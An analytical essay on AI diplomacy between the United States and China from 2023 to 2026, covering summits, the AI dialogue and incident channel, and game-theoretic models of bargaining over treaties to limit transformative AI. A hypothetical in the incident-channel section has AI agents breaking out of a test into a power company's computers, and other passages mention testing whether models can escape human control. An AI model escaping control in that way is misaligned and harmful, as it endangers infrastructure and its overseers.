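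The survey took place six years before ChatGPT, and many of the Chinese graduates in it probably worked in America, so its results are no guide to current opinion. They are evidence against the idea that Chinese scientists have always thought of human-level AI as a distant American fantasy. There appears to be no published survey of officials in both countries on such questions, though their answers would matter more for a bargain. According to a 2026 commentary from Tsinghua University's security centre, the two countries are starting to converge on AI safety, but its examples include Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, none of whom can commit a government to an agreement.

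## What happened when the two governments discussed AI with each other?

Between November 2023 and November 2026, AI came up at six meetings between American and Chinese leaders, and officials held at least two rounds of talks on it. The two governments have put two specific agreements in writing: that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and that a new channel will let each side alert the other to AI incidents. American officials have reported more than that, but much of it is missing from the Chinese accounts.

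### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. Biden mainly wanted China's help against fentanyl and the return of the military contacts that Beijing had cut after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022; AI was a smaller item. According to the White House readout, the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI and to make it safer through talks between the governments. The Chinese foreign ministry listed an AI dialogue first among new areas for cooperation, ahead of drugs and military contacts, but did not say what the dialogue was for. It also reported Xi's complaint that American export controls were harming China's legitimate interests.

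Officials met in Geneva six months later, on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one.

In public statements afterwards, the Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected sternly to American restrictions on their AI industry, and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing the technology. No second round of talks took place before Biden left office.

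China's foreign ministry usually leads talks with other governments whatever the subject, so the make-up of the delegations is weaker evidence of priorities than it looks. The complaint about export controls suggests that Chinese officials took AI seriously, because officials who thought it unimportant are unlikely to have used the first official talks on it to demand better access to computing power. The complaint also suggests that in 2024 Beijing worried more about American policy than about anything an AI system might do by itself.

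The next meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, produced a clearer result. Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both countries should develop military AI prudently. Both governments published the commitment in nearly the same words. The United States, Britain and France had already made the nuclear pledge in 2022, and American officials had been urging China to match it.

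The Lima statement required very little of either government. Neither was known to want a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and they agreed on no way to check each other's compliance. Leaders also did not need a view about AGI to support it. Cold War early-warning computers had given several false alarms, which was reason enough to keep people in charge.

### 2025

Trump and Xi met once in 2025, on 30 October in Busan, South Korea. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists China's promises, including action on the chemicals used to make fentanyl and an end to both its new export controls on rare earths and its retaliation against American chipmakers. According to the Chinese readout, Xi named AI as one of several fields with good prospects for cooperation, along with efforts against money laundering and infectious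 diseases. Trump told reporters that they had discussed chips, but not Nvidia's Blackwell. Neither government reported any discussion of AI's dangers.

### Beijing, May 2026

The first of the three summits of 2026 took place in Beijing on 14 and 15 May, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). AI was on the agenda partly because of Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model. Chinese officials first treated Mythos as American hype, or as a pretext for restricting China's access, writes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026). Then they began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, leaving its telecoms and infrastructure exposed. Lee thought this gave Beijing a real incentive to support an AI safety protocol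 covering misuse, the escalation of cyberattacks and crisis communication.

The leaders, or at least their officials, discussed such a protocol, but they seem to have left Beijing without one. Lee listed it among the things to watch before September, and Paul Triolo wrote in the same forum that the summit had underscored the need for a "real" dialogue on the most advanced AI. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, viewed the meeting more favourably, finding that it had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two countries.

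Most of the results concerned trade. The two governments agreed to set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, and the Board of Trade was to discuss lowering tariffs on about $30 billion of goods on each side. In its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the White House described the deals as "Delivering for American Workers, Farmers, and Industry". Researchers at CSIS, in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), thought Xi wanted to prolong the truce in the trade war and prevent new tariffs and export controls.

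Xi called Taiwan the most important issue in relations with the United States, according to China's foreign ministry, but the White House readout didn't mention it, as Fox News noted. Four months later, the White House fact sheet on Xi's visit to Washington also omitted Taiwan, although the Chinese foreign ministry's readout included it, according to Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026). American summaries are therefore no more reliable than Chinese ones as a guide to what the leaders discussed.

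### Washington, September 2026

AI became a formal item of business on 20 September, four days before Xi arrived at the White House, when Vice Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York. The official Chinese report, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is about trade until its last sentence, which is about AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry then described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI held under the two countries' trade consultations, which had reached their eighth round. The two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva more than two years earlier.

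The Americans came to New York proposing a system for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

Xi was more general when he met Trump on 24 September. He said the two countries had more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete, and should use their strengths "rather than guarding against each other", according to Guangming Online's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). He wanted them to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and had said much the same at the World AI Conference in July. "Guarding against each other" is probably a polite reference to chip controls.

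The Business Times was generous in calling this the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Trump had dismissed those warnings as a hoax ten days earlier, and Xi did not mention any threat to humanity in his published remarks.

The two governments published their lists of outcomes on 26 September, and the entries on AI nearly match. The American list includes a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" with the same purpose, and a channel for "AI incidents".

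The two governments differed over what to call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry replied the same day that it respected Trump's adoption of the term and attached importance to it, according to *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (CNA, 2026). Beijing has continued to write "AI", and apparently accepted Trump's use of the new term without promising to adopt it.

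Beijing had a practical reason, besides pride, to be careful about the term. Its usual Chinese translation, 超级智能 (*chaoji zhineng*), means AI that surpasses people, which Xi has never discussed in his published speeches. An official who adopted it to please Trump would have seemed to announce a change in the Party's view of the technology. The White House reported a mutual agreement, while the Chinese acknowledged only a preference, which is a reason to treat later American claims with caution.

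Both governments described the dialogue as useful, within limits. Beijing called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the United States was committed to talking but would not let the talks "drift toward global governance". He was ruling out the leading role for the United Nations that China had asked for in Geneva.

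### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments have held at least one session of the new dialogue, if the talks in New York count. Both governments evidently count them, because their September lists refer to the "next" exchange, which Xinhua said would take place in November. On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the November talks as upcoming. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session since. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, or the two sides may regard the leaders' conversation as the exchange.

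Neither government has publicly named a permanent head for the dialogue. In practice He Lifeng and Bessent have led it, because they led the talks in which it began. He Lifeng sits on the Politburo and Bessent is in the cabinet, so they are much more senior than Chhabra and Yang, who led the Geneva talks, and can commit their governments to more. But both are economic officials who mainly deal with each other on tariffs, rare earths and investment, and Bessent also chairs the new investment board, so they have more reasons to spend the meeting on subjects other than AI.

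The published purpose, to exchange views on risks and benefits, could cover almost anything. Bessent was more specific in a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and keep human judgement in command, and he wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. The Chinese accounts do not mention comparing test methods, though this could be quite useful because China's regulators do not yet require companies to check whether a model can escape or help build a weapon.

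The incident channel would be useful if, for example, AI agents belonging to a Chinese company broke out of a test and got into the computers of an American power company. American officials might mistake this for an attack by the Chinese state and prepare to retaliate. A Chinese official could use the channel to quickly explain what had happened and pass on what the company knew about stopping the agents. Both governments would be better off, and they could want such a channel without agreeing about AGI or trusting each other very far.

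Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes adds that neither side has said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The threshold for using the channel matters in cases like the break-in at Hugging Face. Beijing would surely have wanted to know about the break-in, but it is hard to say whether it would count as a threat to national security under the American proposal.

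A channel also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The two governments have agreed to set up the AI channel, which some commentators have compared to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, but they have not yet said who will answer it.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

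Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. They gave different accounts of their conversation about AI, and Bessent gave a third the next day.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and should make sure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua reported no reply on AI from Trump. The only specific position it reported from him was that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence.

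Trump told NBC that he and Xi both had a strong interest in "SI" and thought it good to have at least minimal guardrails, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that they had not gone into what "minimum" meant. Without a definition from either side, the agreement does not commit either government to any specific action. Xinhua did not mention guardrails. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts Trump's warning in Shenzhen that rules could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control.

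Bessent reported the most substantial result on 20 November, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

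These are very different commitments. The first would cover a drone choosing a target, and perhaps the automatic guns that warships use against incoming missiles, which may leave a person only seconds to react. The last would change almost nothing, because no army starts a major operation unless someone orders it. Bessent did not say which version Xi had accepted.

Voice of America noted that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement. Bessent could still be right, since the White House had left Taiwan out of its own accounts even though Xi had raised it. But governments usually omit what they would rather not have on record, and Beijing had less reason to hide such an agreement. Xi had just asked for human control over AI, so if Trump had agreed to it for military decisions, Chinese officials would probably have published the fact, as they did after Lima. They may have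 kept quiet because China's armed forces did not want a written limit, but more likely the leaders exchanged general remarks that Bessent described as an agreement.

The United States made its most consequential AI decision of that week outside the talks. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The leading Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia's Blackwell chips through such rentals. Washington was willing to annoy Xi just before a summit to limit China's computing power. But the timing may owe as much to domestic politics, because a scandal over the head of Nvidia and a Chinese national had put the administration under pressure to look firm.

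### How high AI stood on the agenda

In 2026 the two governments had more formal talks and institutions for trade than for any other issue. By September their trade teams had met eight times, and they had two boards, a plan for tariff cuts and a truce that would expire in January. The AI dialogue was part of this trade work. There were no similar formal arrangements for discussing Taiwan, but Xi raised it at every summit and in May ranked it above every other issue. The two governments discussed chips as a matter of trade and security, and Washington made its biggest decision on them without waiting for a meeting.

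AI became more prominent in the talks during the year. In May officials were discussing an AI protocol, but the leaders did not announce one. By September both governments listed a dialogue and a channel on AI among their results. These are seventh of eight items on Xinhua's list, but the order is probably not a ranking, since the fourth item, ahead of trade, is that China and the United States were allies in the Second World War. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs on any subject, but analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

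Xinhua's 13-sentence account of the Shenzhen meeting has one sentence on AI, one on trade and two on Taiwan, with most of the rest on relations in general. By this crude measure, AI had become a regular subject for the two leaders, but it was one of many. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) lists Iran, North Korea and tolls on international waterways among the subjects of the September summit, and in Shenzhen Trump pressed Xi to buy more from American farmers.

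The two sides have partly swapped roles since Geneva. In 2024 the Americans wanted to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese talked about chips. In 2026 Xi asked in both Washington and Shenzhen for human control over AI, while Trump resisted regulation. But the Americans made the practical proposals. Bessent wanted incident alerts and an exchange of testing methods, whereas Xi's published requests did not go beyond principles. China also still wanted fewer American restrictions on its technology.

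All this is reasonable evidence that AI had become a higher priority for both leaders. They had barely mentioned it to each other in 2025, but in 2026 they discussed it repeatedly and gave the follow-up to senior officials. However, a summit can make leaders look more interested than they are, because staff prepare the talking points and neither government publishes how long the leaders spent on each one. Xi might have spoken about human control for half an hour in Shenzhen or read a single sentence from a card. Slow progress on the channel's details suggests that officials still gave AI less attention than tariffs.

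The meetings reveal much less about what either leader believes. Neither Trump nor Xi says in any of the published accounts when AI might match people, or whether the first country to build such a system would dominate. The incident channel doesn't show what they believe either. Lee's account of Beijing's reaction to Mythos is about hackers and exposed networks, and a government that feared only those would want the same channel as one that feared AI escaping human control.

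## Can unequal belief block a bargain that both sides would accept?

An agreement to hold back or share the most powerful AI would require the two governments to give up much more than an incident channel would, so their beliefs would matter more. If one government expects transformative AI soon and the other doesn't, the disagreement can block a deal in which both must make sacrifices now. It is much less likely to block a deal that requires sacrifices only if the AI arrives. Doubt about the danger is a bigger obstacle, because a government that sees no danger in racing expects to gain little from stopping.

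### Why states miss bargains

Political scientists have long studied a similar puzzle about war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, pointed out that fighting is costly, so two rational states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to war. He imagined two people who can either divide $100 or fight for all of it. Fighting costs each of them $20, and each has an even chance of winning, so a fight is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less the $20). Both are better off with any split that gives each of them more than $30. These splits form the bargaining range, and they exist because a fight would waste $40.

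Fearon found two convincing reasons why states might still fail to reach a deal within the range. Leaders may have private information, such as the true quality of their army, and a motive to lie about it. Or they may be unable to commit to keeping a deal, because one of them will later do better by breaking it. He was less persuaded by a third reason, that some prizes can't be divided, since states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on other subjects. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the two main reasons to AI and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

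A race to build transformative AI can be wasteful in the same way as a war. If racing makes a catastrophe more likely, an agreement could remove that added risk for both countries, which would give them a gain to share.

### One deal, two estimates

Suppose that transformative AI, if it arrives, is a prize worth 100. In a race, the United States has a 70 per cent chance of winning the prize and China has 30, but there is also a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. (This is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.) If the AI arrives, racing is therefore worth:

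United States: 0.8 × 70 = 56

China: 0.8 × 30 = 24

Without a deal, the United States and China can together expect 80 from a prize worth 100, and the danger accounts for the missing 20. A deal would remove the danger, give the United States a share *s* of the prize and China the rest, and cost each side 2. The United States thinks the AI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving, while China thinks the chance is 5 per cent.

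If both must pay the cost now, each will sign only if its expected share, less 2, is at least what it expects from racing:

United States: 0.5*s* − 2 ≥ 0.5 × 56, so *s* ≥ 60

China: 0.05(100 − *s*) − 2 ≥ 0.05 × 24, so *s* ≤ 36

The United States needs at least 60 and China will concede at most 36, so there is no deal. China would have to give up 2 for certain in return for a gain it would receive only if the AI arrived. Because it puts the chance of arrival at one in twenty, that gain would have to be at least 40 to be worthwhile. If China, like the United States, thought arrival 50 per cent likely, it would concede up to 72, and both would accept any American share from 60 to 72.

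The deal is blocked because China's estimate is too low to justify the cost, not because the two estimates differ. If the Americans also thought arrival only 5 per cent likely, the estimates would match, but the Americans would then demand at least 96 and the two sides would be further apart. China's estimate would not have to rise as high as the American one for a deal to be possible. If *p* is China's estimate, it will concede up to 76 − 2/*p*, which reaches 60 when *p* is 12.5 per cent. Chinese leaders could therefore have good reason to sign even if they think the AI will probably never arrive.

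The two sides could also agree if the deal cost each of them 0.9 instead of 2, because the United States would then need 57.8 and China would concede up to 58. Governments with very different expectations can therefore agree on low-cost measures but still fail to agree on high-cost ones. This doesn't depend on which country is the doubter, since swapping their beliefs would leave the same gap between what one side needs and what the other would concede.

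### Paying only if the AI arrives

Now suppose that neither side pays anything until the AI arrives:

United States: 0.5(*s* − 2) ≥ 0.5 × 56, so *s* ≥ 58

China: 0.05(100 − *s* − 2) ≥ 0.05 × 24, so *s* ≤ 74

Both sides would accept any American share from 58 to 74. Each side's estimate of the chance that transformative AI arrives multiplies both the value of the deal and the value of racing, so it cancels out when that side compares the two. A leader who thought the chance was one in a million would accept the same terms as a leader who was certain of it.

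Such a promise is a contingent commitment, and several AI treaty proposals use the idea. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews the risk thresholds that researchers have suggested and recommends a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty". *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that Xi and Trump sign a treaty that would affect AI development only if models came too close to being able to cause global threats.

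Other designs depend more on shared belief. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and that they have similar views of its economic benefits. He argues that states willing to negotiate limits on AI would probably share the fear. That is reasonable for the agreement he has in mind, which would from the start cap the computing power used to train a model. He also argues that strong beliefs about nuclear war persuaded states to accept international inspectors, an unprecedented level of outside control. A state needs less conviction to sign a promise that may never require it to give anything up.

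Contingent commitments are hard to write because both governments have to recognise the event that triggers them. Finke, who focuses mainly on when an agreement should end, finds that an accurate condition is usually hard to verify. The same is true of a condition for starting one. Inspectors could measure how much computing power went into a model, but this is only a rough guide to what the model can do. A test of whether it could escape human control would be closer to the concern but much easier to dispute. Companies would also have a reason to stay just below any threshold the governments set.

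Some costs also fall due before the trigger. Inspectors can tell when a model crosses the line only if the two countries already have a way to count chips and examine data centres. In the illustration, a deal remains possible as long as no more than 0.8 of each side's cost of 2 falls due now. An earlier trigger would be safer, because transformative AI may be too powerful to stop once it has arrived. But an earlier trigger would also go off more often when no transformative AI follows. The doubter would then bear costs for what it considers a false alarm, which is the problem the contingent commitment was supposed to solve.

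### Side payments and later defection

A believer can also pay a doubter to sign. Take the deal that failed because its costs fell due immediately, and suppose that the United States covers China's cost of 2 as well as its own:

United States: 0.5*s* − 4 ≥ 0.5 × 56, so *s* ≥ 64

China: 0.05(100 − *s*) ≥ 0.05 × 24, so *s* ≤ 76

Both sides would now accept any American share from 64 to 76. These terms would also hold on the day the AI arrived, because China would receive at least 24, as much as it could expect from racing. So unequal belief about arrival blocks even a costly deal only if the believer cannot or will not cover the doubter's costs.

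Payments can also tempt the believer to ask for too much. In the deal whose costs fall due on arrival, suppose that the United States pays China 1 now in return for a larger share:

China: 1 + 0.05(100 − *s* − 2) ≥ 0.05 × 24, so *s* ≤ 94

A country that doubts transformative AI will arrive will sell its share of the prize cheaply. If the American share is 94, the United States expects to gain 45 from the deal (half of 92, less the payment), compared with 28 from racing. But if the AI does arrive, China will get 4 from the deal and could get 24 by racing. It will then defect if it still can, and the United States will have paid for a promise that China had no reason to keep. China would honour an American share of 74 or less, but it would have accepted those terms without the payment. Side payments can therefore cover a doubter's immediate costs, but they are nearly useless for buying its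 future share at a discount.

According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a state that breaks an agreement improves its chance of winning the race, but both sides lose the reduction in risk. The paper warns that agreements relying only on verification would become unstable and dangerous if leading states thought a rival might risk a catastrophe to gain a decisive advantage.

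The kind of concession the believer offers also matters. The Carnegie Endowment argues against a "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would relax its export controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety. The illustration shows one reason for caution. If the chips raised China's chance of winning a race from 30 per cent to 40, racing would be worth 32 to it instead of 24, and it would no longer honour a deal that gave America more than 66. Offering soybeans or lower tariffs wouldn't make defection more attractive in this way.

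The United States might also be the one to defect. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, studied states that are weak now but expect to become strong. To avoid an attack, such a state promises concessions later, but once it is strong it will want to break the promise. Its rival can see this coming and may attack while it still has the advantage. Powell showed that the same mechanism can explain preventive wars, first strikes and wars over strategic territory. Bargaining breaks down when:

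δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Here M₁ and M₂ are what the rising state and its rival could each secure by force, B is the total value of what they are dividing, and δ discounts the future. The left side measures how far power shifts in one period, and the right side is the bargaining surplus, or what the two states would save by not fighting. A large enough shift in power therefore prevents a deal even if both states know and agree about everything.

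In the illustration, if the AI arrives under the deal and the United States can take 90 of the 100 by itself, China can't count on more than 10, whatever the treaty says. China needs at least 26 to do as well as it would by racing, so it should refuse any deal once it expects that the United States could take more than 74. This problem is probably harder than unequal belief about arrival, because it would remain even if both governments expected the AI on the same day.

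Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI models behave, but they note that current training methods sometimes fail to make models follow them. Dividing computing power between the countries, as in the Institute for Law & AI's plan for a joint laboratory, looks more dependable, because each country could still use its share if the other cheated. Finke would let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about as long as the quickest frontier data centre took to build. This right would make it easier for a doubter to sign, but it would make the agreement less useful to a believer who thinks that four months could decide the race.

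### Doubt about the danger

Changing the date of payment doesn't help a government that sees no danger. Return to the deal whose costs fall due on arrival, and suppose that the United States thinks racing is perfectly safe. Racing is then worth 70 to it instead of 56:

United States: *s* − 2 ≥ 70, so *s* ≥ 72

China still sees the danger and will concede up to 74, so only shares from 72 to 74 remain. If China also thinks racing is safe, racing is worth 30 to it:

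China: 100 − *s* − 2 ≥ 30, so *s* ≤ 68

No share satisfies both. The two governments would be paying 4 between them to remove a danger that neither believes in.

| Who sees the 20 per cent danger | United States needs at least | China concedes at most | American shares that suit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 58 | 74 | 58 to 74 |
| Only the United States | 58 | 68 | 58 to 68 |
| Only China | 72 | 74 | 72 to 74 |
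| Neither | 72 | 68 | None |

The American view of the danger matters more, because the United States is more likely to win and so has more to lose from a catastrophe. But both governments would have a deal worth making even if each put the chance of catastrophe at only slightly more than 4 per cent.

The illustration also makes racing look better than it should, because it treats a catastrophe as no worse than losing the race. If a catastrophe left each country with −100 instead of 0, the United States would settle for 38 and China would concede up to 94. Evidence about the danger could therefore help a bargain more than evidence about when the AI will arrive. A leader who doubts that the AI is coming can still sign a contingent commitment, but one who is sure that it is coming and that it is safe has a good reason to refuse.

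The danger also depends on how the two countries race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. A team is more likely to finish first if it takes fewer precautions, but the winner's level of precaution is also its chance of avoiding a disaster. Each team has a level of enmity towards the others, and at the maximum it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster, as the two countries do in the illustration.

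If two teams are at maximum enmity, and skill and recklessness count equally, the formulas give a 50 per cent chance of disaster when neither team knows its own abilities or the other's. The chance rises to 67 per cent when each team knows both teams' abilities. Halving the enmity reduces these figures to zero and 42 per cent. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous.

The model's precise numbers mean little, but negotiators can draw two lessons from it. Reducing hostility may make a race safer even if the race continues. Any verified agreement requires the rivals to share information about their capabilities, which could make things worse if the agreement later collapsed and both knew they were almost level. But every team in the model expects the AI to arrive and knows the odds of disaster. A real government that dismissed the danger might take fewer precautions than any team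 in the model.

### Disagreement about who would win

Two states can agree about the arrival and danger of transformative AI and still overrate their own chances. In Fearon's example, if both people are sure of winning the fight, each values it at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy them both. In the AI illustration, the danger makes a deal possible despite some overoptimism. If the costs are due on arrival, a deal exists as long as the two countries' estimates of their own chances add up to no more than 120 per cent. If the United States puts its chance at 70 per cent and China puts its own at 50, the only deal both would accept gives the United States a share of 58, and any more optimism on either side would rule it out.

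Something similar happened before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Fearon recounts that Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff gave his own side an even chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese knew more about both armies but couldn't correct the Russians' mistake by announcing how good their own forces were, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe them.

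Fearon's treatment of such cases assumes that two rational people with the same information would reach the same estimate, which game theorists call a common prior. Under this assumption, people disagree only because each knows something the other doesn't, and sharing that information would end the disagreement. The assumption is doubtful for AI, because experts who read the same papers give dates for human-level AI that are decades apart, and there is no earlier case of transformative AI to learn from.

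Yildiz, in *Bargaining Without a Common Prior*, dropped the assumption and found that open disagreement need not delay a deal. In his simplest example, two people are dividing a dollar that will lose part of its value tomorrow (say 30 per cent) and be worthless after that. Each is certain that he will make tomorrow's offer and so take everything that is left. Both therefore want at least 70 cents today, and they wait. Yildiz then lets the dollar last for four days, losing 30 per cent each day, with each person certain that he will make every later offer. On the second day, neither will accept less than 49 per cent of what remains, because each expects to do that well by holding out until the fourth. Whoever makes the second day's offer can therefore keep only 51 per cent, which is worth about 36 cents today. Because both will stay so confident, neither expects to gain much by waiting, and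 they agree on the first day, when the dollar easily covers both demands.

This result is only partly reassuring about AI. It concerns optimism about shares in a future agreement, and Yildiz warns that people may still wait if they are optimistic about an alternative to agreement. Racing is such an alternative. The result also requires that people don't change their minds drastically. In a later paper, Yildiz explains that when they might, a party may delay because it expects events to prove it right. American negotiators might wait for the next generation of models to convince Beijing, while Chinese negotiators wait for the boom to end, with each side expecting better terms next year. A contingent commitment removes this reason to wait, because its terms don't depend on how likely either side thinks transformative AI is.

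Scholars also disagree about whether optimism on both sides can cause a war between rational states. Fey and Ramsay argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* that it can't, using the example of a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. They bet on who has the higher number, but only if both agree, and each pays a small fee if the bet goes ahead. Alice has rolled a four, so she is more likely to win than lose against a random roll. But Bob would not bet on a three or less, so if he accepts, she can at best tie, and she would still pay the fee. Bob reasons the same way, so neither bets on a four. The same argument then rules out a five, and finally a six, which could only tie with another six. Two rational leaders who both want to fight should likewise conclude that at least one of them has misjudged the odds.

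Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object that this argument depends on either side being able to impose peace, even on terms that the other finds worse than war. Unlike Alice, who loses nothing by declining a bet, a state that declines to fight can still be attacked. Slantchev and Tarar think optimism causes war by making states bargain too hard.

Their mechanism is easy to reproduce with the AI numbers. Suppose that the United States doesn't know whether China's chance of winning the race is 30 per cent or 40, and makes one final offer with costs due on arrival. It can ask for 66, which China will accept either way, or for 74, which China will accept only if its chance is 30. The safe offer gives the United States 64 after costs. The tough one gives it 72 if China accepts, and a race worth 48 if China refuses. If *q* is the American estimate that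 China is the stronger competitor, the tough offer is better when:

72(1 − *q*) + 48*q* > 64, so *q* < 1/3

An American government that thinks China is less than one-third likely to be stronger will ask for 74. If China is stronger, the two countries will race, even though the safe offer would have left the United States better off than a race and China no worse off.

Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, argue that when either side can start a war, war can occur without optimism on both sides, and such optimism does not always lead to war. That may be right, but optimism matters for AI as long as it can make a deal fail. Slantchev and Tarar's model fits an AI race better, since either country can race without the other's consent. The original theorem also assumes that leaders start with the same prior beliefs. Fey and Ramsay found that it still holds when leaders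 make some ordinary mistakes, such as ignoring bad news, but that optimism can cause war if leaders start with different beliefs that private information does not explain.

### Attention

All these calculations assume that both governments consider the deal, but leaders have to find time for it first. The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argue in *The Politics of Attention* (2005) that governments can deal seriously with only a few problems at once. They neglect most warnings until one becomes impossible to ignore, and then they often overreact. Policy on a subject can therefore stand still for years and then change very quickly.

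Negotiating takes up leaders' time immediately, even when a contingent commitment postpones all the other costs. Suppose that the United States would take 66 of the prize, the middle of the range that both sides would accept when costs fall due on arrival. If the AI arrives, each country will be 8 better off than in a race. But before they know whether it will arrive, the Americans value that gain at 4 (half of 8) and the Chinese at only 0.4 (a twentieth of 8). If the leaders' time were worth 1 to each country, the United States would want to negotiate and China would not. Even the most generous terms that the United States could accept would be worth only 0.8 to China. So although the estimates of arrival cancelled out of the terms, they still determine whether the more doubtful country will negotiate.

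Even when beliefs are equal, a lack of attention can block a deal. If China also valued the deal at 4, but its leader could instead spend the week settling a trade dispute worth 6, the trade dispute would come first, and something else might come first the following week. A government that believes in AGI may mistake this for disbelief and waste effort arguing about AGI, when it needs to make the subject more urgent or less demanding of the other leader's time. It could let lower officials draft most of the agreement, or attach AI to a subject that the other leader already cares about. If that subject is trade, though, a quarrel over tariffs could end the talks on AI.

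If Jones and Baumgartner are right, an accident could bring a neglected deal to the top of both leaders' agendas within days. The leaders would be more likely to use the opportunity well if their officials had already drafted the terms.

### Suspicion

People tend to offer or accept deals that favour them, so the other side's eagerness for a deal is a reason for a doubter to reconsider its value. Economists call this problem adverse selection. Alice should worry when Bob accepts her bet, and China should worry if the United States offers it money now for a larger share of a prize that China thinks may never exist.

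China breaks even on the American offer to pay 1 now for a share of 94 only if it puts the chance that transformative AI arrives at exactly 5 per cent. If the offer makes Chinese leaders suspect that American laboratories have seen something remarkable, and they raise their estimate to 6 per cent, they should refuse. A contingent commitment at a fairer share avoids this problem, because China would be content with it however likely it thought arrival was.

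China may also suspect a trap, in which the United States persuades it to stop and then carries on in secret. Suppose that an honest deal gives the United States 66, but that if the Americans cheat, China will get nothing and still bear its cost of 2. China's suspicion that they will cheat is *t*:

32(1 − *t*) − 2*t* ≥ 24, so *t* ≤ 0.24

A suspicion of about one in four that America plans to break the agreement is enough to make China refuse. More generous terms should not reassure it much, because a government that plans to break an agreement can promise anything. Denials would not help either, since in Fearon's model a statement that costs nothing to make does not change the rival's behaviour. In July 1914 Russia warned that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, and Germany's foreign secretary dismissed what he expected from St Petersburg as "blustering". To be believed, America would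 have to send a costly signal, such as letting inspectors into its largest data centres before China gave up anything.

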